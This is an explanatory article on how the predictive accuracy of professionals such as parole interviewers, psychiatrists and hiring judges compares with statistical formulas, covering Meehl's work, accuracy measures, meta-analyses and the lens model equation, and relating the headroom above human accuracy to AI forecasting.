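# Expert judgment against statistical models: how far human accuracy falls short of what is attainable

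## What is compared: people, formulas and the best attainable accuracy

Professionals in many fields have to predict how individual cases will turn out. A parole board estimates whether a prisoner will offend again, a doctor estimates how long a patient will live, and an admissions committee estimates how well an applicant will do in their studies. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared such predictions with those of simple formulas that use the same records, and more recently with those of amateur forecasters who have unusually good track records. These comparisons provide evidence about how accurate people are at a task and how accurate any predictor could be.

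In Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, a prisoner nearing the end of the minimum sentence met an interviewer from the state's parole board. The interviewer had read the case file (five to ten minutes was typical), asked about conduct, attitudes and plans, and afterwards filled in a questionnaire that included ratings of the risk of future crime and the prospects under supervision. Carroll, Wiener and colleagues (1982), in *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making*, followed 838 of the released prisoners for a year. About a quarter failed by the board's definition, mostly by returning to prison or absconding. None of the interviewers' ratings had a significant relation to who failed. The largest correlation with any outcome was .06, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. (They did better at a narrower task: among the 88 parolees convicted of new crimes,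 the rating of "assaultive potential" correlated .27 with the seriousness of the crime. Past heroin use alone correlated .45.)

The board's research staff then fitted a formula to three facts: the type of offence, the length of the conviction record, and the number of minor rule infractions in the last year in prison. Its correlation with failure was .22, which is better than the interviewers' .06 but still poor. Predicting that every parolee would succeed would have been right just as often as the formula. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the interviewers, because 34 percent of the prisoners to whom they gave a poor prognosis never entered the follow-up, against 10 percent of the others, and losing the extreme cases lowers a correlation.

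The interviewers used clinical judgment, which in this literature means combining the evidence on a case in one's head, whatever the profession. The formula is an example of mechanical prediction, which means combining the evidence by a fixed rule, such as a formula, table or algorithm, so that the same file always yields the same answer. Researchers also call this statistical or actuarial prediction. Each piece of evidence, such as a prior conviction, is called a cue.

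Headroom is the difference between the accuracy people reach on a task and the best accuracy attainable. The Pennsylvania formula gives only a rough minimum for the headroom, because a better rule might predict more accurately from the same information. Carroll and colleagues considered several reasons why the interviewers did so badly. Recidivism may be close to unpredictable from the information in the file, in which case there was hardly any headroom. Or the interviewers may have been inconsistent, weighed the right cues wrongly, or relied on the wrong cues, all of which a better predictor could avoid.

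The size of the gap matters to arguments about AI because a more capable system can predict better than people only where people fall short of what is attainable. Some authors read the evidence as showing that there is a lot of room for improvement, others as showing that the best attainable accuracy is low and that no amount of intelligence would raise it much. The Pennsylvania result partly supports both readings, since the formula predicted better than the interviewers but was still not very accurate.

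### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the comparison its standard form in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) restates it as the question of how to combine a set of facts about a person (life history, interview ratings, test scores) into a prediction. The question is about combining evidence, whoever collected it, so a formula can include an interviewer's impression, as one did in Pennsylvania. When Carroll and colleagues looked for predictors of a new conviction there, one of the three they found was the interviewer's rating of the prisoner's alcohol problems, even though the interviewers' overall forecasts were nearly worthless.

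Meehl also proposed ground rules, which *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) sets out. Both methods should use exactly the same data, and the formula should get no credit for fitting chance patterns in the sample used to build it. A common correction for such chance fitting lowers the Pennsylvania formula's figure from .22 to about .21, but it doesn't account for the staff having picked three variables from a longer list.

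Researchers have often broken the same-data rule, nearly always by letting the professional see more than the formula uses. When the professional then does better, the extra information may be the reason, and a formula that included it might have done as well. The extra information cannot explain cases where the formula does better. Meehl reviewed between 16 and 20 studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the professionals or better. Later meta-analyses tested this pattern on far more studies.

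### Hit rate, correlation and Brier score

An older parole study shows what the different measures of accuracy capture. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored parolees from three Illinois prisons on 21 factors, giving one point for each favourable factor, and tabulated how many men at each score had violated parole. Laune's *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability* reports that Illinois later hired sociologists to score the men coming before its parole board in the same way. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints Burgess's table, which covers 1,000 men. The violation rate was 1.5 percent among the 68 men with 16 or more points and 76 percent among the 25 men with four or fewer. The rate for the whole group works out to 28.5 percent.

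A hit rate is the share of predictions that turn out right. Predicting that nobody will violate is right for 71.5 percent of these men. Using the table to predict violations, which means predicting one only for men with six points or fewer, raises the hit rate to 75.7 percent. Errors fall from 285 to 243, or by about 15 percent. This is close to the average reduction of 16 percent in a check of 22 published tables that Schuessler cites. The hit rate is a crude measure, though, because men with a 1.5 percent risk and men with a 44 percent risk both count as "will succeed".

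Hit rates also depend on which cases are counted. Burgess also had prognoses from prison psychiatrists, and Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* gives Meehl's figures for two of them. Their predictions of success were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the tally of points. Their predictions of failure were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the tally. But both psychiatrists could skip cases they considered doubtful, and nobody knows how often they did, while the tally was applied to everyone.

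Correlation uses the whole range of the predictions. Its square is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, so .22 corresponds to about 5 percent and .06 to less than half of one percent. Correlation can rise while the hit rate stays the same, as in Pennsylvania, because a yes-or-no prediction changes only when a rule moves someone's predicted risk past one half. It is unaffected by the general level of the forecasts, so an interviewer who overstated every risk by 20 percentage points would have the same correlation as one who did not. Grove and Meehl treated the difference between hit rates of 50 and 60 percent, or between correlations of .50 and .57, as about the smallest that should count as one method outperforming the other.

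When forecasters state probabilities, the measure of accuracy must also take the level of those probabilities into account. The usual measure is the Brier score. For yes-or-no events, the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines it as the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, a forecaster might give a 90% chance of rain on a day when it rains, 60% on a day that stays dry, and 20% on another dry day. The squared differences are (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 and (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04, and their mean is 0.137. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

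Forecasters get the lowest, and so the best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes that rain has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming that rain is certain raises the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% raises it to 0.25.

Brier scores are reported on two scales. The meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed the score, added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, rain and no rain alike, so for two-outcome questions his scores run from 0 to 2 and are exactly double those from the single-outcome formula. The three forecasts above score 0.273 on his scale. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a US government forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, also used his scale. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a 75% forecast of something that then happened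 scores 0.125, where the single-outcome formula gives 0.0625. Current benchmarks use a scale of 0 to 1, so a reader who doesn't halve an old tournament score before comparing it with a new benchmark score will think the old forecasters did twice as badly as they did.

A good score requires more than calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) gives an example of ten daily forecasts, with rain on three of the days. A forecaster who said 30% every day would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. On Brier's scale, where lower is better, that forecaster would score 0.42. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 because they generally gave rain a higher probability on the wet days than on the dry ones.

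When the Good Judgment Project's leaders call one group 20% better than another, they appear to mean a 20% lower Brier score, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. How much of the possible improvement this represents depends on the lowest attainable score. A drop from 0.20 to 0.16 is a fifth of the possible improvement if a perfect score of 0 is attainable, but four fifths if no forecaster could get below 0.15.

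### Error that no predictor can remove

That floor is the irreducible error, which remains even when a predictor makes perfect use of the available information. It depends on what that information is, as Burgess's table shows. If a forecaster knows only that a man belongs to this group of 1,000, the best possible forecast is 28.5% for everybody, which gives a Brier score (0 to 1) of 0.204. If the forecaster also sees each man's points, the best forecasts are the violation rates in the table, and the score falls to 0.158. Nobody could do better on these men from the banded points alone, because men in the same band look identical. Someone who could read the complete files might well do better.

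So 0.204 and 0.158 are both irreducible, each with its own information. (Both figures are also a bit generous, since the rates come from the same men they are scoring. When a later researcher applied a 1938 Illinois table to men paroled in 1939 and 1940, violations ran about 13 percent below what the table predicted.)

Dawes and colleagues distinguish influences that nobody has measured yet from those that nobody could measure in time. A genetic disposition might one day become a usable cue. A parolee's chance meeting with old friends in the first days out of jail probably never will, because it has not happened when the board decides. Better data could therefore reduce the errors caused by unmeasured dispositions but not those caused by chance meetings, at least for forecasts made on the day of the hearing. The distinction is blurry in practice, and other people might attribute to a missing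 cue what Burgess attributed to luck.

Some of the error comes from the outcome records. Carroll and colleagues note that some parolees commit crimes without getting caught, and that parole officers may watch some people more closely and charge them more readily. Someone who predicted exactly who would offend would therefore still make some errors when scored against conviction records.

### Which people?

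"Human accuracy" can refer to the accuracy of the average professional, the average of many professionals' answers, the best individual, the best team, or people working with tools, and these can differ widely. In one study that Meehl reviewed, 14 counselors predicted the grades of 543 college freshmen. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation and three were more accurate, though not significantly so. Meehl worried that the "best" clinician may be only the luckiest of a mediocre group, and he thought it would take repeated testing to tell skill from luck.

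The same study shows that people with tools are a difficult baseline to interpret, because whether the tool counts as helping depends on the comparison. Counselors who knew the equation's prediction tended to do worse than the equation alone, though the result was borderline. Yet the weak predictors caught up with the good ones once they could use the table.

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) defines four senses of "superhuman" by squared error. In the weak sense, a computer's error is no larger than the average of the individual people's errors. In the medium sense, it is no larger than the error of their averaged answer. The strong sense requires the computer to match the best single person, and the super-strong sense requires it to match the closest person on every question.

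The accuracy of an average forecast depends on the direction of the individual errors as well as their size. Suppose two forecasters estimate tomorrow's temperature in two cities. The first misses by 3 degrees in one city and 1 degree in the other, and the second misses by 2 and 6. If the first is always too high and the second always too low, their errors partly cancel when their forecasts are averaged. If both are always too high, the errors don't cancel.

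| Error to match (mean squared error) | Misses in opposite directions | Misses in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: average of the two people's errors | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Medium: error of their averaged answer | 3.25 | 9.25 |
| Strong: error of the better person | 5 | 5 |
| Super-strong: smaller error on each question | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A program with an error of 4 beats the better forecaster in both versions, but it loses to the plain average of the two forecasters when their misses cancel. When their misses are in the same direction, a program with an error of 7 beats the average but loses to the better forecaster. This is why Cunningham says the medium and strong senses cannot be ranked. A headline that an AI system "beats human experts" could describe any of these results.

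Cunningham's list leaves out teams whose members talk to each other, which can be harder to match than either an average or an individual. In the figures AI Impacts quotes from the Good Judgment Project, teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. The super-strong sense is also an odd standard, because nobody knows beforehand who will be closest, and with enough guessers someone will always be closest by luck. None of the four standards is the best attainable accuracy, since a system could meet all four and still fall far short of it if every expert lacks the same crucial cue.

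## Formulas against professionals: the head-to-head studies

A head-to-head study compares professionals' predictions with a formula's on the same cases, then checks both against what later happened. Because the cases are the same, neither method benefits from easier ones. Any difference in accuracy must come from how each method combined the evidence, from extra information the professionals had, or from luck.

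Wittman's 1941 study, as described by Grove and Meehl, followed this design. Before patients with schizophrenia had electroshock therapy, the psychiatric staff met and rated each patient's prognosis. Wittman's scale predicted the outcome from 30 items in the social history and psychiatric examination. Some items were fairly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, while others were staff interpretations, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or "oral" character in the Freudian sense. Wittman set the weights by judgment, based on the importance earlier studies had given each item, so the weights could not reflect chance patterns among these patients. After treatment, the staff met and placed each patient in one of five outcome categories. The table shows the share of patients in each category whose outcome each method had predicted correctly.

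| Outcome | Psychiatrists correct | Scale correct | Number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |

Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. Predicting "unimproved" for everyone would have been right 41% of the time. The staff who judged the outcomes probably knew the earlier prognoses, which should have helped the psychiatrists. Much of the scale consisted of the psychiatrists' own impressions, so they had noticed things that predicted the outcome but lost most of the predictive value when they combined them into a prognosis.

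Vrieze (2016), in the lecture notes *Clinstix*, describes a similar result for 193 patients who died of Hodgkin's disease. Pathologists rated several features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings were not associated with how long the patients survived, but a formula using the pathologists' ratings of the separate features was.

### What the meta-analyses found

Wittman's gap is far larger than usual. The psychologist William Grove and four colleagues searched for every comparison of this kind published in English since the 1920s on health or human behaviour. Grove and Meehl summarised the results in 1996, and the full analysis appeared in 2000. It excludes studies in which the two methods judged different people, or in which clinicians could skip difficult cases that the formula had to predict. If one method had more information, it also had to have everything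 the other used. In practice, clinicians always had at least as much information as the formula, and in most studies they had more.

Grove's team found 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons, on matters as different as medical diagnosis, parole violation and bankruptcy. They took the median difference within each study and counted it as a tie if it was smaller than the gap between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that rule, formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and 64 were ties. According to Vrieze, the counts in the final version are 63, 8 and 65. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate.

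If the two methods were equally good, clinicians should have won about as many of the studies with a clear winner as formulas did. Grove and Meehl looked for a pattern in the eight studies that clinicians won, hoping to find a field in which clinicians do better, but found none in the subject or the profession. They attributed the eight results to chance and to the clinicians' extra information.

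The ties are harder to interpret. Grove and Meehl would credit them to the formula, because a formula usually costs less. That is sensible advice for a hospital choosing a method, but cost doesn't affect how much more accurate the professionals could be. A tie also doesn't show that the professionals were good, since both methods will do badly when the available evidence has little to do with the outcome. *Prognostic predictions in psychosis* (2025) compared psychiatrists and trainees with a machine-learning model at predicting whether patients' symptoms would remit. It measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher probability of remission to a random patient whose symptoms remit than to a random patient whose symptoms do not, so .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The psychiatrists averaged .58 and the model scored .59. Both had a Brier score of 0.28, which is worse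 than the 0.25 they would have got by predicting 50 percent for every patient.

A later meta-analysis, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006), covered only predictions by mental health practitioners. It drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies spanning 56 years and found statistical methods "somewhat" more accurate overall. In the most stringent sample, with 48 effect sizes, the advantage was 13 percent. Its size varied with the kind of prediction, the setting, the type of formula and how much information the practitioners and the formulas each had.

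In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) compared formulas with human judges in hiring and university admissions. They accepted a study only if both predicted exactly the same outcome and, with one partial exception, the formula used only information that the judges could also see. They also rejected formulas whose designers had chosen the predictors after checking which ones worked. This left 25 samples from 17 studies, with the following average correlations between prediction and outcome.

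| Outcome | Formula | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Job advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| University grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes, such as finishing the degree | .47 | .46 |

Before any correction for chance fitting, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings reached .74 and the formula .54. Chance fitting exaggerates some of the formulas' wins, because it greatly inflates a formula's correlation in a small sample. In one sample of only 35 employees, the formula reached .78 and the assessors .35. The strictest correction eliminated the formulas' lead for two of the five outcomes but did not reverse it for either.

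These three meta-analyses draw partly on the same old studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sets of studies would be. For example, a 1943 comparison of college counselors with a grade formula appears in both Meehl's 1954 review and the list of Kuncel and colleagues. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (2025), Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and gathered 31 studies that directly compared risk assessment tools with unaided judgments of who would reoffend, 45,673 judgments in all. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgments did, even after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies.

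Unaided professionals may do worse than formulas partly because they lack a checklist, and not only because of how they combine the evidence. With many of these tools, the assessor rates a fixed list of items and then gives an overall rating of risk instead of using the total score. Chevalier (2017) compared the overall ratings with the totals in 69 samples with 10,871 people. The overall ratings had an average AUC of .701 and the totals .698, and the difference was significant in only 8 samples. Assessors who have just scored every item may simply be following the total, but their judgment at the last step did not reduce accuracy.

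### Extra correct predictions per 100 cases

An advantage of "10 percent" can mean 10 percentage points, which is ten more correct predictions in every 100 cases, or it can mean a ratio, in which case the formula is right 66 times in 100 if professionals are right 60 times. The 13 percent reported by Ægisdóttir and colleagues appears to be a ratio, equivalent to about 53 correct predictions where clinicians make 47. A reasonable estimate is therefore that a formula gets between 5 and 10 more cases right in 100 than the average professional, which still leaves it wrong in 30 or more if the professional was right in 60.

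Grove's team measured differences on a transformed scale, on which the same effect means fewer additional correct predictions when the professional is already accurate. An effect that raises accuracy from 50% to 60% would also raise it from 80% to about 87%, or from 90% to about 95%. It removes a fifth of the errors when accuracy starts at 50%, and half of them when it starts at 90%. The average also combines very different results. About half the studies showed no difference of practical size, and most of the others showed a difference larger than the average.

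To see what these correlations mean for hiring, suppose that half of all applicants would do a job well and that an employer hires the top 30 percent. If predictions and performance both follow bell curves, about 63 of every 100 people hired will be good employees when the employer uses judgment with a correlation of .28, and about 71 when it uses a formula with a correlation of .44. Hiring at random would produce 50. Kuncel and colleagues, who considered a range of shares of suitable applicants, say that using judgment loses about a quarter of the gain from selection. In this example it loses more than a third. The formula's correlation still accounts for only 19 percent of the variation in job performance, compared with 8 percent for judgment.

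### Medical studies with a different result

Doctors do better in these comparisons than one would expect from the older meta-analyses. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies of 13 medical conditions. A diagnostic prediction rule turns a few findings into a probability of disease or a recommendation to test. The review counts both missed diagnoses and false alarms in healthy patients.

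Rules and doctors missed similar shares of diagnoses in 36 of the 46 comparisons, and in nine of those 36 the rule raised fewer false alarms. In eight comparisons the rule missed more diagnoses, and it made up for that with fewer false alarms in only two of them. In the remaining two comparisons the rule missed fewer diagnoses but raised more false alarms, so no rule did better on both counts.

Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the differences to thresholds. A doctor who dreads missing a blood clot will send patients for a scan at a lower probability than the rule requires. That doctor will miss fewer clots and order more needless scans, even if the doctor and the rule are equally good at ranking patients by risk. Which is preferable then depends on how bad each mistake is, and the comparison is weak evidence of which uses the patient's information better.

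The AUC avoids this problem because it does not depend on a threshold. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, used it to compare clinicians with models that predict the course of an illness. Across the 39 studies that examined how well each method ranked patients, the median AUC was .73 for the models and .71 for the clinicians. Of 124 direct comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, 35 favoured the clinicians and 31 favoured the models. All the evidence on calibration favoured the models, but it came from only four studies. So the clinicians ranked patients by risk about as well as the models did, but were less accurate about how high the risk was. Of the 41 studies in the review, 39 had a high risk of bias. Also, a non-significant difference in a small study is weak evidence that two methods are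 equal.

Intensive care provides the most direct challenge to Grove and Meehl's claim that there is no replicated example of expert judgment outperforming a formula. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) combines 12 studies in which physicians and scoring systems predicted, within 24 hours of admission, which patients would die. It measures accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a "will die" prediction among patients who died divided by the same odds among survivors. Both physicians and scoring systems were at most moderately accurate, but the physicians' ratio was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08).

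The physicians may have been more accurate because they see signs at the bedside that no scoring system records, or because they learn within days or weeks whether the patient lived. Either would be evidence of skill. But they also take part in decisions about life support, so a prediction of death may help bring about the death, which would inflate their accuracy without showing skill.

Newer statistical methods have not settled whether models predict better than clinicians in medicine. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024), a machine-learning model made correct predictions for 67 percent of patients in treatment for self-injury and their therapists for 63 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure* (2026), a study of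 infants with very low birth weight, the model scored 79 out of 100, while the clinicians' median score was 52 and their best was 60. Medical professionals may therefore have almost no room to improve on one task and a great deal on another.

### Objections to the comparisons

In most of Grove's studies, the professionals had more information than the formula, although practitioners often object that the studies deprive them of their usual information, above all a conversation with the person. In the 1943 study, counselors predicted the grades of new students. The formula used only an aptitude test and the high school record. The counselors had both, plus further tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form on the student's life and an interview. Their predictions correlated .69 with grades for women and .35 for men, compared with .70 and .45 for the formula.

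Interviews do not generally appear to help professionals compete with formulas. According to Vrieze, the average effect in favour of formulas was .20 in studies where the clinician had an interview and .07 in the rest. If clinicians are right 50 times in 100, a formula would be right about 69 times in the studies with interviews and 57 in those without. The two groups of studies may differ in other ways, so the interviews may not explain the larger gap.

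The objection is stronger against studies that gave professionals only test scores. In a well-known study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, 29 judges looked at 861 patients' profiles on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and decided whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg's rule, which added three of the questionnaire's scales and subtracted two others, was more accurate than every judge. But clinicians would not normally diagnose a patient from a profile alone.

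Goldberg's result bears more directly on the complaint that the researchers did not test the best experts, because his best judge also lost to the formula. Extensive practice did not close the gap. Across Grove's 136 studies, neither training nor experience made a noticeable difference to how well clinicians did against formulas. In the psychosis study, psychiatrists with an average of 15 years of experience predicted no better than trainees with four. A clinician may still be exceptional, but Grove and Meehl argue that the claim needs a track record to support it. If one or two clinicians in 100 beat the formula, anyone who claims to be among them without having counted their correct predictions is probably wrong.

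This reply is a good argument against exempting an individual clinician, but it is weaker evidence about the limits of human accuracy. Years in a profession are a poor measure of skill, and these studies seldom selected people for unusually accurate earlier predictions. The results show how far the ordinary professional falls short of a formula, but not how well the most accurate people could do.

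A formula may also benefit from the choice of outcome. Researchers often fit it to the same measure they later use to judge accuracy, while the professional may have had something broader in mind, as when an admissions committee cares about originality as well as grades. The figures from Kuncel and colleagues give this some support, because the formulas' lead almost vanished for academic outcomes other than grades. But the gap is among the widest for job performance, where the outcome is supervisors' ratings and personal impressions should count for most. In Wittman's study the hospital's own staff decided who had improved, and the psychiatrists' predictions were still much less accurate than the formula's. The objection fits the diagnostic rules best, because doctors plainly balanced missed cases against false alarms differently from the way the rules did.

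### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. In his example, an equation gives a probability of .90 that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would still rely on the equation. The broken leg decides the case, but the equation has no term for it because broken legs are too rare to appear in the data used to build it.

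The argument does show that a formula's accuracy is not the highest attainable. A person who used the equation and also noticed every real broken leg would do better than the equation, but it is hard to do that without mistaking other cases for broken legs.

A yes-or-no prediction shows how demanding this is. Suppose a formula is right in 70 of 100 cases and a professional reverses it in ten. If the professional picks those ten no better than at random, seven reversals would introduce errors and three would correct them, for a net loss of four correct predictions. To improve on the formula, the professional has to find cases where it is wrong more than half the time, although it is wrong only 30 percent of the time overall. If the formula is right in 90 of 100 cases, ten random reversals would produce a net loss of eight.

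In practice people overrule formulas too often. Goldberg's judges still did worse than his rule when they could see its answer before giving their own. Vrieze likewise concludes from the wider literature that clinicians who are allowed to overrule a formula end up less accurate than the formula. A real broken leg is a fact that almost anybody would accept as decisive. Professionals more often have only an impression, such as that a prisoner seemed sincere, and treat it as equally decisive. If an exception keeps recurring, the designers can add it to the formula. The remaining exceptions are rare, so even handling them perfectly would change few predictions in most fields. Intensive care may be different, if the signs that physicians see at the bedside are both common and informative.

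### When experts do become accurate

Some experts are very good, so a general human inability to learn cannot explain the poor results of parole interviewers and psychiatrists. In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau listed professions that research had found to be competent, such as weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters, and others that it had not, such as clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers. Doctors and nurses appeared on both lists. Shanteau traced the difference to the tasks. Experts tend to do well when they judge physical things rather than human behaviour, when similar problems recur, and when they can find out whether they were right.

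Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with stable links between cues and what follows, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. The links don't have to be certain. A poker player can become skilled at a game in which the better hand often loses, because the odds stay the same from one evening to the next.

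Scrabble meets both conditions, because the value of a word stays fixed and the player sees the score at once. Ruscio (2006) describes how players who study and practice a great deal come to find optimal or nearly optimal plays with apparent ease, and holds up their training as a model for clinicians. But a psychotherapist, who sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark and may become very good at choosing the next one, seldom finds out what became of the patient five years later. Kahneman and Klein concluded that a professional can have real skill in one part of a job and none in another, and may not be able to tell the difference. In the self-injury trial, the therapists' confidence had no detectable relation to their accuracy, and they did not become more accurate as they made more predictions and treated more patients.

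The two conditions fit most of the head-to-head results. Intensive-care physicians soon learn which patients died. The Pennsylvania interviewers had weak cues and predicted outcomes a year or more away. Calling an environment stable only because its experts are good risks circularity, but a formula's accuracy provides an independent check on whether the cues carry usable information. The infants' growth was fairly predictable by that check, yet the clinicians had not learned to predict it.

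## Why simple formulas win: consistency and weights

A professional who predicts less accurately than a formula given the same file may be inconsistent, making different predictions from similar files on different days, or may consistently give the cues in the file the wrong weights. Psychologists separate these two faults with the lens model equation, which Hammond, Hursch and Todd derived in 1964 and Tucker soon put into its usual form. The name comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who thought that people see the world indirectly, through cues, as if through a lens.

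### The lens model equation

To use the equation, a researcher needs a set of cases with the cues, one judge's predictions and the outcomes, all as numbers. The researcher then fits two linear formulas to the same cues. (A linear formula multiplies each cue by a fixed weight and adds up the results.) One formula predicts the outcomes. The other predicts the judge's own predictions, which makes it a model of the judge, and fitting it takes no knowledge of the outcomes at all. The judge's accuracy, r_a, is the correlation between the predictions and the outcomes, and it works out as

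r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

- R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for them. It measures how predictable the outcome is from these cues.
- R_s is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the model of the judge. It measures how consistently the judge sticks to a linear rule, whether or not the rule is a good one.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas. It is 1 if the judge weighs the cues in the best proportions, and it falls as the judge's weights depart from them.
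- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge tends to predict more than usual in just those cases where the outcome is higher than the best formula predicts. The judge then knows something beyond the linear rule, such as a telling combination of cues.

The equation makes no assumption about psychology. Every outcome and every prediction consists of a part that the cues predict linearly and a remainder. Fitting the formulas leaves both remainders uncorrelated with the cues, and therefore with both linear parts. The correlation between the two linear parts gives the first term, and the correlation between the two remainders gives the second.

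Suppose that R_e is .70, R_s is .75, G is .80 and C is .10. The first term is .80 × .70 × .75 = .42. The second is .10 × .71 × .66, or about .05, so the judge's accuracy is about .47. Replacing the judge with the model of the judge raises R_s to 1 and removes the second term, because the model uses only the linear rule. Accuracy is now .80 × .70 = .56. Correcting the weights as well raises G to 1 and accuracy to .70. The judge's predictions explain 22 percent of the variation in outcomes, the model of the judge explains 31 percent, and the model with corrected weights explains 49 percent.

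The losses of .09 from this judge's inconsistency and .14 from bad weights depend on which fault is corrected first. Correcting the weights first would raise accuracy from .47 to .57, and making the judge consistent would then add .13. The components multiply, so the accuracy lost to one fault depends on how bad the other is. The figure of .70 is the best accuracy a linear rule can attain from these cues. A nonlinear rule, or a linear rule with another cue, might do better.

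The model of the judge is more accurate than the judge whenever it gains more accuracy from consistency than it loses by leaving out the judge's extra knowledge. In the example, the gain is .14 and the loss is about .05. C would have to be about .30 for the judge to match the model.

### Models of the judge

In 1923, Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, suggested that linear formulas could show what corn judges had in mind when they rated corn. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) is the best-known test of whether such a formula might judge better than the person it copies. Goldberg reused the ratings from the MMPI study of psychotic and neurotic patients. For each of the 29 clinicians, he fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's ratings from the questionnaire's 11 scales, then checked both the ratings and the formula against the actual diagnoses.

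The model was more accurate than the clinician it was based on in 25 of the 29 cases, and no clinician was much better than their model. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, 72 percent were still more accurate than their clinicians, so the advantage did not come from fitting and testing on the same patients.

The improvement was small, though. The clinicians' average correlation with the diagnosis was .28 and their models' was .31, while the best linear formula reached .46. The average R_s was .77, so there was some inconsistency to remove, but the clinicians also had a little valid knowledge that a linear model could not capture (C was .08). In one of the seven hospital samples, where C was .19, the clinicians averaged .20 and their models only .13. Most of the gap to .46 came from the clinicians' weights, which their models reproduced.

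Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians produced a correlation of .35, higher than the typical model's. A model of the averaged ratings did slightly worse, at .33. Averaging had already cancelled much of the individual clinicians' random variation while keeping the nonlinear knowledge they shared. An organisation that can afford to have many people judge every case may therefore gain more from averaging their judgments than from modelling any one person's. A model is cheap, though, and works where nobody has recorded the outcomes. Goldberg's example was a suicide prevention centre whose staff seldom learn what happened to a caller.

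One early study seemed to favor the experts. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to pick out the 30 firms among 60 that would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios that the officers had requested. Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the officers were right about 74 percent of the firms and their models about 72 percent. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them, 72 percent of the models did better than their officers. A linear formula can fail because a useful cue is measured on an unsuitable scale. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80 percent of the firms correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better.

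### The average components

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these components for 259 tasks from 78 papers and found that people can reach similar levels of cognitive performance in noisy tasks and predictable ones. Low accuracy therefore does not by itself show that people handled the cues badly, because they may have handled them as well as usual in a task where R_e is low.

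*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) covers 31 studies with 49 tasks, from rating the severity of heart failure to forecasting a magazine's advertising sales. It excludes studies that gave judges feedback during the task. Average accuracy was .39, and the average components were .73 for R_e, .77 for R_s and .63 for G. Putting these averages into the equation gives the bottom row below, which is approximate because not every study reported every component.

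| Accuracy (correlation with the outcome) | Judge | Same weights, perfect consistency | Best linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|
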